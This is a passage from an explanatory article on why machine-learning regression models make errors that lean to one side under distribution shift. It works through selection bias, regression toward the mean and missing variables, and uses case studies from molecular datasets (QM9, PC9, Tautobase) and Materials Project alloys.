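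Other kinds of model make errors that lean differently on the same data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes a test in which models predicted the heating load of buildings, which rises with the area of glass. The models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%, where the observed load averaged 25.4 kWh/m².

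| Model | Prediction at 40% glazing | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 22.8 | −2.6 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 24.5 | −0.9 |
| Gaussian process | 21.9 | −3.5 |

A tree-based model sorts inputs into bins and predicts from the training labels in each bin. Every input beyond the last split falls into the outermost bin, so these models repeated the value they had learned at 25%. The neural networks' predictions continued the trend. The Gaussian process's predictions turned back down, because that method returns to a preset average far from its training data.

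The sign of a tree-based model's error therefore depends on whether the true function rises or falls, even if that function is a straight line. A finely split tree trained on A would predict about 1 for every x above 1, with a mean signed error of −1.33 there. Trained on B, it would predict about 0.25 for every x below 0.5, which is 0.17 too high on average. The tree's error changes sign when the datasets are swapped, so comparing the two directions separates an offset from a bend only for models that extrapolate in a straight line.

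Measured errors can also lean positive. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) removed all compounds containing one element from a materials database, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed compounds. The models predicted formation energy, which is a compound's energy relative to its pure elements. For 85% of the elements, a graph neural network called ALIGNN explained more than 95% of the variation in the energies, but hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were among the exceptions. Every model they tested predicted formation energies too high for hydrogen and fluorine compounds, which makes the compounds look less stable than they are.

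For oxygen, the deep-learning models also tended to overestimate energies, but the tree-based models overestimated them for low-energy compounds and underestimated them for high-energy ones. To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first model's errors and checked which inputs the corrections relied on. For all three elements, the corrections relied much more on chemical composition than on crystal structure. The relation between chemistry and energy that the models had learned from other elements did not hold for these three.

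### A variable missing from the inputs

Suppose the label also depends on something that the model does not receive, such as a temperature that nobody recorded:

y = f(x) + cz

The model can only learn the average effect of z at each x in the source, so its average error on the target at that x is

c × (average z in the source − average z in the target)

If z has the same average in both datasets at each x, it adds scatter to the errors but doesn't shift them to one side. If z raises the label and is higher in the target, the predictions are too low. If only one of those conditions is reversed, the predictions are too high. As with an offset, swapping source and target also reverses the direction of the errors.

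In one test with this structure, Lawal and colleagues calibrated a carbon monoxide sensor against a reference instrument on data from before December 2004, then used it through the following winter without including the season as an input. For each hour, a Gaussian process gave a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. From December to March, the range contained the true value in only 69% to 74% of hours each month. Checks on held-out hours from before December did not reveal the problem, because the change came with the season.

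A missing variable looks the same as a label offset in the data. If z is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B, and raises y by 0.2, the result is exactly the second version of the running example. Items that appear in both datasets can help separate the two causes. A label offset gives these items different labels in A and B, but a fixed property of the item does not, because its value is the same in both datasets.

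### Selection on the outcome

Sometimes the label itself helps to decide which items enter a dataset. Suppose the labels at some x follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the collector drops every item with a label above 1. The labels that remain have a mean of

−φ(1) / Φ(1) = −0.242 / 0.841 = −0.29

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the share of it to the left of a point. A model trained on this dataset learns −0.29 as the average, so on an uncut dataset it predicts 0.29 too low. If the collector drops low labels instead, the sign flips.

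In general, if the labels at x have mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ, and the cut is at c, the mean after the cut is

μ(x) − σ · φ(a) / Φ(a), with a = (c − μ(x)) / σ

The error is larger where more of the labels lie above the cut. With σ = 1 and c = 1:

| True mean at x | Mean after the cut | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.06 | −0.06 |
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

The true mean rises by 2 from the top row to the bottom, but the mean after the cut rises by only 1.26. Selecting on the outcome therefore both shifts and flattens the relation between input and label.

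Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed that this is a case of a missing variable. Suppose y = βx + u, where u is the part of the label that x does not explain, and an item enters the dataset if w(x) + v > 0, where v is a standard normal variable. If u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and u has standard deviation σ, the average label among the selected items is

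βx + ρσ · λ(x), with λ(x) = φ(w(x)) / Φ(w(x))

An ordinary regression on the selected items leaves out λ(x), so the estimated effect of x absorbs part of it. λ(x) is close to zero where nearly every item is selected and grows where few are. When ρ is positive, items with unusually high labels for their x are more likely to be selected, and the model predicts too high for the population. When ρ is negative, it predicts too low, and when ρ is zero, selection causes no bias. Heckman also proposed a two-step correction that estimates λ(x) and then adds it to the regression.

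Heckman applied the method to women's labour supply in the 1977 working paper that preceded the article. Wage data exist only for women who work. If having children affects whether a woman works but not what employers would pay her, a regression on working women can still show a false link between children and wages.

*Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in transplant data, where a patient's inclusion depends on how long the graft survived. A standard survival model trained on such data substantially overestimates graft survival for some patients.

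This kind of selection distorts the relation between input and label only if the input doesn't fully determine the label. In the running example, x determines y exactly, so dropping every point with a label above 0.25 from A removes the inputs above 0.5. The remaining inputs keep their correct labels, and any lean in the errors comes from extrapolating into the removed region. The same is true of DFT energies. A dataset of mostly low-energy arrangements of atoms has correct labels but few high-energy arrangements, and potentials trained on such data often have energy surfaces that are too soft.

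Selection can also happen at test time. Even a perfect forecast of the average of the possible outcomes is too low for the hot days and high winds that turn out to be extreme. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), responds to an earlier study of AI weather models that aimed to predict this average. The models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. This pattern was presented as evidence that the models cannot extrapolate, but predicting the average could also produce it.

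The truncated normal shows why the errors grow. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecast is always 0, which is right on average. The forecast's mean signed error is −1.53 when it is scored only on outcomes above 1, and −2.37 when it is scored only on outcomes above 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored forecasts on all cases, whether or not a record was broken, and used AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes. For heat and cold records, these systems did better than a leading physics-based system at almost every margin and lead time.

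### The pull towards the training mean

The same effect appears on an ordinary plot of predictions against labels: high values tend to come out too low and low values too high. For least-squares regression with normally distributed data, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give the average error among items whose true label is y:

average error at y = (R² − 1)(y − μ)

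Here μ is the mean label and R² is the share of the labels' variation that the model explains. With R² = 0.75, predictions are on average 0.5 units too low for items with labels 2 units above the mean, and 0.5 units too high for items with labels 2 units below it. The average error over all items is zero.

If someone picked the target items for their high labels, the model's predictions for them are too low on average. Part of the label does not depend on the inputs x, so no model can predict it, and picking high labels favors items where that part is high. The model is not at fault, because its predictions are still right on average across all items with the same x. If the target differs from the source only in its inputs and the model is right at every x, the errors don't lean to either side.

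Regularisation adds a pull of its own. It penalises large coefficients during training so that the model does not fit noise. For a straight line with a penalty of k times the squared slope, the fitted slope is

slope = Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + k)

The line still passes through the average point of the training data, but it is flatter. In the running example, setting k = 1/12 halves the slope to 0.5. The mean signed error on A remains zero, but on B it goes from −0.67 to −1.04.

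Averaging has a similar effect. A random forest predicts an average of training labels, so it cannot predict a value above the highest one. A forest trained on A cannot predict above 1, although B's labels go up to 4. Predictions near the top of the training range also tend to be too low, because they average over neighbours that mostly have lower labels.

Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, measured the pull in simulations with 100 training items and 100 test items from the same distribution. These are the average signed errors for the quarter of test items with the lowest labels and the quarter with the highest, when the true relation was linear:

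| Model | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | +0.39 | −0.41 |
| Lasso | +0.56 | −0.58 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | +0.70 | −0.68 |
| Random forest | +0.76 | −0.77 |

Part of each error is the unavoidable effect of unexplained variation. The differences between the models come from how each one regularises or averages.

Noise in the inputs, unlike noise in the labels, also flattens predictions. If the true inputs have standard deviation r and the measurement errors have standard deviation s, the slope of a fitted line shrinks by the factor

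1 / (1 + (s/r)²)

When measurement errors are a tenth as large as the spread of the inputs, the loss is 1%. It rises to 10% when the errors are a third as large as the spread, and to 50% when the two are equal. Ting found the same losses in a neural network with thousands of parameters. More data does not help, because the model still predicts from distorted inputs.

Within the source, the errors at the two ends cancel. They stop cancelling when the target's labels lie mostly on one side of the source's mean. If a model keeps only a fraction k of each input's true distance from the source mean, then

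mean signed error on the target = −(1 − k) × (target mean − source mean)

With k = 0.9 and a target mean 5 units higher, the predictions average 0.5 too low. If the target mean is lower, they average too high. Differences between groups shrink as well. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes this for poverty estimates from satellite images. Predictions for both the treated and the untreated group move towards the overall average, so the estimated effect of the treatment is too small. This can occur even when R² on held-out data is high.

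Far from the training data, the pull can make a model predict nearly the same value for every input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight pairs of training and shifted datasets. The easier it was to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to a single constant. That constant was roughly the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the mean training label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants learned in training. The pattern had exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network.

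This seems to conflict with the straight-line extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found, but the difference may be due to the inputs. Xu and colleagues increased the size of the inputs along a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues used inputs such as rotated digits and sketches, which differ in pattern more than in size. When the true value keeps rising, both kinds of extrapolation can give predictions that are too low, but by different amounts.

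### What the inputs cannot reveal

The inputs of two datasets can show how much of the target lies outside the source, but not which way the errors will lean there. To see this, replace the truth in the running example with one that follows x² up to x = 1 and then falls in a straight line:

y = 1 − (4/3)(x − 1) for x > 1

Dataset A and B's inputs are unchanged, so the fitted line and all the predictions are the same. But the mean signed error outside the overlap is now +1.0 instead of −1.0, and +0.667 over all of B. Any measure of overlap or distance that uses only the inputs gives the same value in both cases.

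One model can even err in opposite directions on two target datasets. *Crystal Fractional Graph Neural Network for Energy Prediction of High-Entropy Alloys* (2026) reports a model that tended to predict energies that were too low for simulated crystals of 1,024 atoms and too high for crystals of 54 atoms. Its developers had not yet identified why. Mixing the two sizes in one test set would let some of the errors cancel.

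Predicting which way the errors lean requires outside information, such as knowing that heating load rises with glazing or that a collector discarded high values. Without it, someone has to label some target items.

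## What happened when models trained on QM9 and PC9 were tested on each other's molecules?

Glavatskikh and colleagues trained one model on QM9 and another on PC9, then tested each on the other dataset, so we can compare transfer in both directions. These tests combine all the sources of error described above. Some target molecules are also in the source dataset, others contain chemistry that the source lacks, and the two datasets' labels differ.

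### Two collections of small molecules

QM9 contains 133,885 molecules with up to nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms, which can be carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine. They come from GDB, an enumerated catalogue of supposedly stable, realistic molecules. Leguy, Glavatskikh and colleagues explain in *Scalable estimator of the diversity for de novo molecular generation* (2021) that GDB's makers discarded strained molecules, acyl fluorides and other reactive compounds. QM9 includes only about a third of GDB's molecules in this size range.

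Glavatskikh and colleagues built PC9 from PubChemQC, a database of DFT calculations on about three million PubChem molecules. They kept the molecules within QM9's limits on size and elements. This left 99,234 distinct molecules, of which 18,357 are also in QM9.

The original count of molecules shared by QM9 and PC9 was based on InChI, a standard text code for chemical structure. Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction*, also compared InChI codes but could not reproduce that count, and found about 21,700 shared molecules. Matched molecules can still give a model different inputs, because two molecules with the same code can differ in shape or in the position of a hydrogen atom. Some matched pairs had very different geometries.

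Each dataset is more varied than the other in some respects. PC9 has 97 kinds of functional group (a small arrangement of atoms with characteristic chemistry, such as the OH of an alcohol), while QM9 has 71. But QM9 has more than twice as many ring skeletons, 24,844 against 11,883. About 40% of PC9's molecules have no ring, compared with 10.5% of QM9's.

The datasets also differ in electron pairing. In QM9's molecules, every electron is paired with another of opposite spin. PC9 also includes 4,442 radicals, which have one unpaired electron, and 883 triplets, which have two.

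### Errors in both directions

The model was SchNet, a neural network that calculates an energy contribution for each atom from its surroundings and adds the contributions up. Besides the total energy, Glavatskikh and colleagues predicted the energies of two orbitals: the highest one that contains electrons (HOMO) and the lowest empty one (LUMO). These are the MAEs:

| Source | Tested on | Total energy (kcal/mol) | HOMO (eV) | LUMO (eV) |
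|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | QM9 test split | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| PC9 | PC9 test split | 1.6 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QM9 | PC9, shared molecules | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| QM9 | PC9, other molecules | 8.9 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PC9 | QM9, shared molecules | 3.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PC9 | QM9, other molecules | 4.2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The errors on shared molecules are a poor measure of how well the models handle new chemistry. The QM9 model trained on 82% of QM9, so it had probably seen most of the shared molecules. Its error of 3.0 on them mainly reflects differences between the two datasets' labels and geometries.

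SchNet's error of 1.0 when trained and tested on QM9 is high, given that it reached 0.3 on the energy researchers usually predict from QM9. That energy includes the molecule's vibrational energy at absolute zero, which Glavatskikh and colleagues subtracted because PC9's energies lack it. Busk and colleagues' related network predicted energies almost equally well with or without the vibrational energy, so SchNet's extra error probably came from how it was trained.

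### What the linear correction hides

The transfer errors in the table were calculated after a linear correction. QM9's larger basis set lets the DFT calculation reach lower energies, so QM9's labels are consistently lower than PC9's for the same molecules. The differences vary, and their distribution peaks near 20 kcal/mol. To compensate, Glavatskikh and colleagues fitted a straight line from the predictions to the target dataset's DFT energies and measured the errors that remained.

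Without a correction for the offset between the datasets, a model trained on QM9 would predict about 20 kcal/mol too low for a typical PC9 molecule, and a model trained on PC9 would predict too high for QM9. The offset alone would be more than twice the reported MAE of 8.9 kcal/mol. Removing it requires labelled molecules from the target dataset.

We can check the direction and size of the offset against the correction that Busk and colleagues fitted in their own version of the swap. They predicted atomisation energies, which are what remains of a molecule's total energy after subtracting the energies of its separate atoms. For a model trained on QM9, their correction was

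corrected energy = 1.0038 × prediction + 1.1428 eV

At −80 eV, a typical value for molecules of this size, the correction raises the prediction by 0.84 eV, or 19 kcal/mol. For a model trained on PC9, the correction had a slope of 0.9994 and a constant of −0.6830 eV, so it lowers the same prediction by about 15 kcal/mol. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign, as expected for a label offset.

A fitted line can also absorb errors that have nothing to do with the labels. Suppose a model's predictions are 20 too low for every target molecule because of an offset, and another 40 too low for 10% of them because it misjudges their chemistry. The mean signed error is −24, so fitting a constant by least squares would add 24 to every prediction. The remaining errors of +4 and −36 would average to zero, even though the chemistry errors were all underestimates.

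Glavatskikh and colleagues used Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence on the fit. In this example, the Huber correction would add only slightly more than 20, so the tail would remain visible. But they do not specify which target molecules they used for the fit. If these included unshared molecules, the correction may have removed some of the bias caused by unfamiliar chemistry. Busk and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their line only on shared molecules.

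### The one-sided tail

After the correction, 5,305 of the 80,877 molecules found only in PC9 still had energy errors above 30 kcal/mol. They make up 6.6% of these molecules, so they account for at least about 2 kcal/mol of the 8.9 kcal/mol MAE.

Radicals and triplets make up about 5% of PC9 but 47% of these outliers (2,476). All 883 triplets are outliers, as are a little over a third of the radicals. SchNet receives only the elements and positions of the atoms, not the number of unpaired electrons. That number is an extreme case of the missing variable in the earlier formula. Because QM9 contains no molecules with unpaired electrons, a model trained on it could not learn their effect even if the number were an input.

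Neutral radicals are mostly a gap in QM9's coverage. They have an odd number of electrons, which follows from their list of atoms, so a model could learn to recognise them from suitable training data. For triplets, the input itself is incomplete, because they have an even number of electrons, like ordinary molecules, and only their geometry can distinguish them.

Glavatskikh and colleagues report that the network always overestimates the stability of radicals and triplets. Because a more stable molecule has a lower energy, these predictions are too low. But they also describe the errors on PC9-only molecules as biased towards "overestimated energy", which would normally mean predictions that are too high. The two statements agree if "energy" here means the size of the energy that holds the molecule together. Predictions for the rest of the tail are probably too low as well.

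Other outliers contain functional groups that QM9 lacks. These are the MAEs of the model trained on QM9 for some groups in PC9:

| Functional group | Molecules in PC9 | Molecules in QM9 | MAE (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroperoxide | 717 | 0 | 45.4 |
| Diaryl ether | 22 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Peroxide | 430 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Azide | 358 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Acyl fluoride | 105 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Hemiacetal | 819 | 0 | 2.8 |

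Hydroperoxides and peroxides contain a single bond between two oxygen atoms, with a strength of roughly 35 kcal/mol, compared with about 85 for a typical carbon–oxygen bond. A model trained without oxygen–oxygen bonds may well treat them as ordinary strong bonds and predict too low an energy. The difference between the two bond strengths, about 50 kcal/mol, is close to the observed error for hydroperoxides, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

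Hemiacetals are also absent from QM9, but the model predicts them better than it predicts most common groups. A hemiacetal has an OH group and an ether oxygen on the same carbon atom. QM9 has more than 10,000 secondary alcohols and 24,000 dialkyl ethers, so the model was trained on many examples of both parts. Because SchNet adds up contributions from individual atoms, it can often make accurate predictions for molecules that combine familiar atomic surroundings in a new way.

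It is unclear how the remaining outliers divide between groups. Glavatskikh and colleagues attribute 1,320 of them to diaryl ethers, peroxides and diarylamines, but their table lists only 1,180 such molecules in PC9, even including hydroperoxides. Another 568 contain rare groups that their software did not recognise.

### Why the PC9 model transfers better

The QM9 model's error was 5.9 kcal/mol higher on unshared molecules than on shared ones, while the PC9 model's was only 0.8 kcal/mol higher. Glavatskikh and colleagues attribute this difference to PC9's greater chemical diversity, but there are several other possible explanations.

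The label offset is not a good explanation for why transfer is worse from QM9 to PC9 than in the other direction. It affects both directions by a similar amount, and the errors on shared molecules are nearly equal (3.0 and 3.4). The orbital energies have no such offset, because the differences between the datasets centre on zero, but transfer is still much worse from QM9 to PC9.

In their version of the test, Busk and colleagues trained models on either 112,108 molecules found only in QM9 or 77,615 found only in PC9. Excluding the shared molecules from training made this a cleaner test. The models trained on QM9 had an MAE of 0.419 eV (9.7 kcal/mol) on PC9, while those trained on PC9 had an MAE of 0.117 eV (2.7 kcal/mol) on QM9. A larger training set would not explain the lower error of the PC9 models, because QM9 is the larger dataset.

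Part of the asymmetry arises because PC9 is harder to predict for any model. When models are trained and tested on the same dataset, errors are 1.6 times as high on PC9 as on QM9 for SchNet, and about twice as high for the network of Busk and colleagues. We can adjust for this by dividing each transfer error by the error of a model trained on the target dataset. The error from QM9 to PC9 is then 1.3 times the reverse error for SchNet, instead of 2.1 times, and 1.8 times for the other network, instead of 3.6. This adjustment may overcorrect, since PC9 is harder partly because it is more diverse.

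Radicals and triplets, which only PC9 has, also make PC9 harder for the QM9 model, but they are only part of the reason it does worse than the PC9 model does on QM9. For eight kinds of molecule that are common in QM9, including alkynes and secondary alcohols, the QM9 model's MAE on PC9 is between 5.4 and 8.2 kcal/mol, while the PC9 model's MAE on the same kinds in QM9 is between 4.2 and 4.7 kcal/mol.

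That leaves diversity, but it matters how we measure it. QM9 has more ring skeletons, so by that measure its model should transfer better. Leguy and colleagues, while building a merged dataset called OD9, counted the different surroundings of individual atoms out to one, two or three bonds. They first removed radicals and molecules whose structure changed when they recalculated it. Since they also counted the surroundings in the union of the two datasets, we can work out how many occur in both:

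| Distance | In QM9 | In PC9 | In both | QM9's also in PC9 | PC9's also in QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bond | 229 | 1,295 | 227 | 99% | 18% |
| 2 bonds | 28,053 | 39,725 | 10,037 | 36% | 25% |
| 3 bonds | 376,852 | 223,127 | 55,519 | 15% | 25% |

Within one bond of an atom, PC9 contains nearly all the environments found in QM9, but QM9 lacks most of those in PC9. Within three bonds, QM9 is more varied, and neither dataset comes close to containing the other. Only the short-distance counts match the direction of the asymmetry in transfer, which makes chemical sense because an atom's nearest neighbours determine most of its contribution to the energy.

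The evidence supports the diversity explanation reasonably well if diversity means the variety of local bonding, but that evidence is a correlation across two datasets. Neither group tested the explanation directly by adding the missing bonding environments to QM9 while keeping its size fixed.

### Predicting the energies of tautomers

In *Impact of the characteristics of quantum chemical databases on machine learning predictions*, Vazquez-Salazar, Boittier and colleagues (2021) compared the datasets without the label offset and without PC9's radicals and triplets. They trained the neural network PhysNet on each of five datasets and tested all five models on Tautobase, a collection of tautomers, which are forms of a molecule that can convert into each other and differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and usually a double bond. The tautomerisation energy is the difference in energy between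 two tautomers.

For each model, the researchers recalculated the test molecules at the level of theory of its training data. The labels therefore follow the same rule in source and target, and the remaining errors come from the model and its coverage. Besides QM9 and PC9, they used ANI-1, which has 24 million geometries of about 57,000 molecules, mostly in distorted shapes. ANI-1x is a subset of 5 million geometries chosen to be informative, and ANI-1E has only the undistorted shapes. The MAEs are in kcal/mol:

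| Source | Own split | Tautomerisation energy | Energy of a single tautomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 0.10 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| PC9 | 0.69 | 2.60 | 6.90 |
| ANI-1E | 0.27 | 3.66 | 15.20 |
| ANI-1 | – | 4.59 | 13.40 |
| ANI-1x | – | 1.68 | 1.80 |

Of the models trained on the first three datasets, the PC9 model had the highest error on its own split but the lowest error on tautomerisation energies. For molecules with up to nine heavy atoms, its error was below 1 kcal/mol, while the QM9 model's error was about as high as it was overall. The PC9 model therefore keeps its advantage even without PC9's radicals and triplets, and with fewer training molecules than QM9.

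On the energies of single tautomers, however, the QM9 model did better overall. Tautobase includes many molecules with more than nine heavy atoms, and QM9 has more molecules near the top of the size range, which probably helps its model predict larger molecules. Which dataset transfers better depends on both the target and the diversity of the source.

The sign of the errors also depended on the training dataset. For the same single tautomers with up to nine heavy atoms, the QM9 model tended to predict energies that were too low and the ANI-1 model energies that were too high. Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues report these as shifts toward positive and negative errors, respectively, because they define the error as the DFT energy minus the prediction, the reverse of the convention used here.

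The direction of the error can also change with molecule size. For larger molecules, every model, including the one trained on QM9, had a long tail of predictions that were too high. A correction fitted on small molecules could therefore make predictions for large ones worse.

When a model's errors for two tautomers have the same sign, they partly cancel in the tautomerisation energy. If a model predicts both forms 5 kcal/mol too low, the difference between them is still exact. This is why PC9's error falls from 6.90 to 2.60 in the table, and why a model with a large systematic error can still be useful for comparing similar molecules.

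### Can the model tell when it is wrong?

Busk and colleagues used the swap mainly to test whether a model can estimate its own uncertainty. They trained five networks with different random starting values. Each network m predicted an energy μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the variance of the whole ensemble was

total variance = average of σ_m² + variance of the five μ_m

The first part is the label noise that the networks predict, and the second is how much their predictions differ. The predictions should differ more for molecules unlike the training data.

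They disagreed more on PC9, but far too little to match the size of their errors. Busk and colleagues used the shared molecules to rescale the predicted variances so that they matched the observed squared errors. For a model trained and tested on QM9, this shrank the variances to about a third on average. For the model trained on QM9 and tested on PC9, it multiplied them by 135, which makes the error bars roughly twelve times as wide. For the model trained on PC9 and tested on QM9, the factor was about 6.

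After rescaling, the ensemble predicted a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.744 eV for the unshared PC9 molecules, close to the actual 0.741 eV. It also assigned high uncertainty to molecules with large errors. But this result required PC9's labels for some 21,600 molecules. Without them, the ensemble would have greatly underestimated its errors.

The uncertainty estimates also had weaknesses that rescaling could not fix. Among the predictions with lower uncertainty, the estimates barely varied and did not help rank molecules by error. The predicted percentiles did not match the observed ones, because the errors on PC9 did not follow a normal distribution. The method puts a symmetric range around each prediction, so it can show that an error is likely to be large but not whether the prediction is too high or too low.

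Busk and colleagues' ensemble fitted QM9 much better than SchNet did, but showed no matching improvement on PC9. Its own-split error on QM9 was 0.23 kcal/mol, less than a quarter of SchNet's. On the unshared PC9 molecules, its error was 9.7 kcal/mol, compared with SchNet's 8.9. The two studies fitted their corrections differently, so the small difference between the PC9 errors means little.

### Newer models

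Nobody appears to have repeated the full test in both directions with models from 2025 or 2026. QM9 remains a popular benchmark, partly out of habit. *RGBChem* (2025) acknowledges the drop in accuracy from QM9 to PC9 but still uses QM9 because many earlier studies did, which makes the results easier to compare.

Related tests suggest that the problem persists. *BOOM* (Antoniuk et al., 2025) tested models on molecular properties outside their training distribution and found that current foundation models for chemistry did not extrapolate strongly. Models with more built-in assumptions about molecules could do well when the property was simple and specific. Some newer models take charge and spin as inputs. These inputs would help with triplets if the training data included them, but would not supply missing chemistry such as the oxygen–oxygen bonds of peroxides.

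*DeepHartree* (2026) describes a test in one direction only, from QM9 to a dataset called OE62. A model trained on QM9 was tested, without further training, on 1,000 larger molecules from OE62 containing only elements found in QM9. The mean absolute error was 9.4 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, or about 11 kcal/mol for a 50-atom molecule. The per-atom error did not grow systematically with molecule size. The model predicts several components of the energy separately, and their errors were larger but partly cancelled in the total.

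## What happens when a dataset leaves out part of the space?

In the tests on QM9 and PC9, gaps in coverage and differences in labels both add to the errors. Two cases from materials science isolate the effect of the gaps better, because the source and target labels come from nearly the same DFT settings. In one, a crystal database expanded into a region it had barely covered. In the other, the training data for a group of interatomic potentials included few arrangements of atoms far from equilibrium.

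### New alloys in the Materials Project

The Materials Project is a growing public database of DFT calculations on crystals. In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model trained on an old version could predict the properties of materials added later. They used the graph neural network ALIGNN, which its developers had trained on the June 2018 version. On test materials from that same version, its formation energy error was 0.022 eV per atom.

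For the target, Li and colleagues chose alloys containing only metals from a list of 34, from lithium to barium. By November 2021 the database had 7,800 of these alloys, 5,539 of which were not in the 2018 version. On the new alloys, ALIGNN's MAE was 0.297 eV per atom, more than 13 times its error on its own test split.

The model still did reasonably well on new alloys with formation energies below 0.5 eV per atom. Above that level, many of its predictions were too low by 0.5 to 3.5 eV per atom, errors nearly as large as the energies themselves. Some alloys with energies above 1 eV per atom got negative predictions. A positive formation energy means an alloy is less stable than its separate elements, so a search based on these predictions would have picked out some very unstable alloys as promising. A change in how the Materials Project calculates its labels is an unlikely cause, because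 it would have to shift the labels of high-energy alloys by whole electronvolts and barely change the others.

The range of the training labels doesn't seem to explain why the model's predictions are too low. Most of the alloys of this kind in the 2018 data have formation energies between −1 and 1 eV per atom, so the model might be unable to predict higher values. But its predictions are already far too low for alloys with formation energies between 0.5 and 1. For alloys above 1, the predictions are far below 1 rather than levelling off near it.

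ALIGNN predicted some alloys reasonably well even though they also lay outside the range. Crystallographers sort crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups, and the 2018 data had only four of these alloys in space group 38, with similar energies. The 2021 version added 1,045 more, most of them well outside the energy range of those four.

How often an element appears in the training data does not explain the errors either. Few of the training alloys contain potassium, rubidium or caesium, yet the errors for new alloys with these metals were small. Across the 34 metals, the rank correlation between the number of training alloys containing a metal and the error on new alloys containing it was only 0.06. The correlation was −0.42 when all training materials containing the metal were counted, not just alloys, but it disappeared among metals with more than 1,000 such materials.

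Most of the badly predicted alloys combine three elements and belong to space group 71. That group had few training examples, but so did space group 187, where 15 training alloys were enough for good predictions on 538 new ones. Within space group 71, the model did well on alloys with energies in the range of the training examples.

A combination of features set the difficult alloys apart. Li and colleagues described each alloy by 90 numbers calculated from its composition and structure. They plotted the alloys with UMAP, a method that draws such data on a flat map while trying to keep similar items close together. Most of the badly predicted alloys formed a cluster away from all the training alloys.

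The island is unusual in two features. One measures how much the distances from an atom to its neighbours vary, and the training alloys covered only the lowest third of its range. The other is the average number of neighbours, and the training alloys did not cover the lowest fifth of its range. The difficult alloys are strongly distorted crystals whose atoms have few neighbours, and the 2018 data had almost none of these.

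The map has some weaknesses as evidence. Principal component analysis, a simpler way to flatten the same data, showed no clear clusters. ALIGNN also doesn't use the 90 features. Li and colleagues relied on them because models that do use them made predictions similar to ALIGNN's, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.83.

### Why some simpler models lost less accuracy

Li and colleagues gave the same task to three simpler models. The errors are in eV per atom, and the root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight than the MAE does:

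| Model | MAE, 2018 test split | MAE, new alloys | Increase | Root-mean-square error, new alloys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.022 | 0.297 | 13.5 times | 0.747 |
| XGBoost | 0.075 | 0.239 | 3.2 times | 0.537 |
| Linear forest | 0.108 | 0.327 | 3.0 times | 0.606 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 | 4.3 times | 0.879 |

The increases in error make ALIGNN look worse than it was, because it started from a small error. The random forest's error grew by a smaller factor, but it was the least accurate model on the new alloys. Only XGBoost beat ALIGNN on both measures. The linear forest beat ALIGNN only on root-mean-square error, because it made fewer very large errors.

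A linear forest fits a linear model first and then trains a random forest on the remaining error. The random forest can't extrapolate, but the linear model continues a trend beyond the training data. Li and colleagues checked this by removing the features whose values in the new alloys go far beyond the training range. Without those features, the linear forest did no better than an ordinary random forest.

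XGBoost and the linear forest also benefited from the rest of the 2018 database, which includes oxides and many other compounds. When Li and colleagues trained them only on alloys of the 34 metals, the two models lost their advantage over the random forest, so the other materials must have helped them predict the missing region.

### Filling the gap with 50 examples

Li and colleagues then added some of the new alloys to the random forest's training data. They chose the random forest because retraining ALIGNN takes far more computation. Adding 50 alloys drawn at random from all the new ones gave an MAE of 0.27 eV per atom, while adding 50 from the island on the map gave 0.13. Random selection needed about five times as many alloys to reach 0.13.

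The improvement came from better predictions for the other alloys in the region. Fifty alloys are less than 1% of the target, so even if each had been wrong by 4 eV per atom, correcting only those would have lowered the MAE by less than 0.04. It actually fell by about 0.25, from 0.382 to 0.13.

Li and colleagues got slightly better results by instead choosing the new alloys for which the three simpler models' predictions differed most. This worked almost as well as an idealised selection that used the true energies to find the random forest's largest errors. Neither the map nor the differences between predictions require labels for the target, so a researcher can use them to decide which DFT calculations to run. The random forest's own uncertainty estimate was a worse guide, because any cutoff missed many bad predictions and flagged many good ones.

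These results are for a random forest on one set of alloys. Most of the error came from a single compact group, which is the easiest kind of gap to fill.

### When a missing element is not a gap

Leaving out a whole element often does less harm than leaving out some distorted alloys. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues included more than 700 tests on three databases, each leaving out an element, as described earlier, or another chemical or structural group. The models did well on most of them. When all crystals of any one space group were removed, ALIGNN still explained more than 95% of the variation in formation energy.

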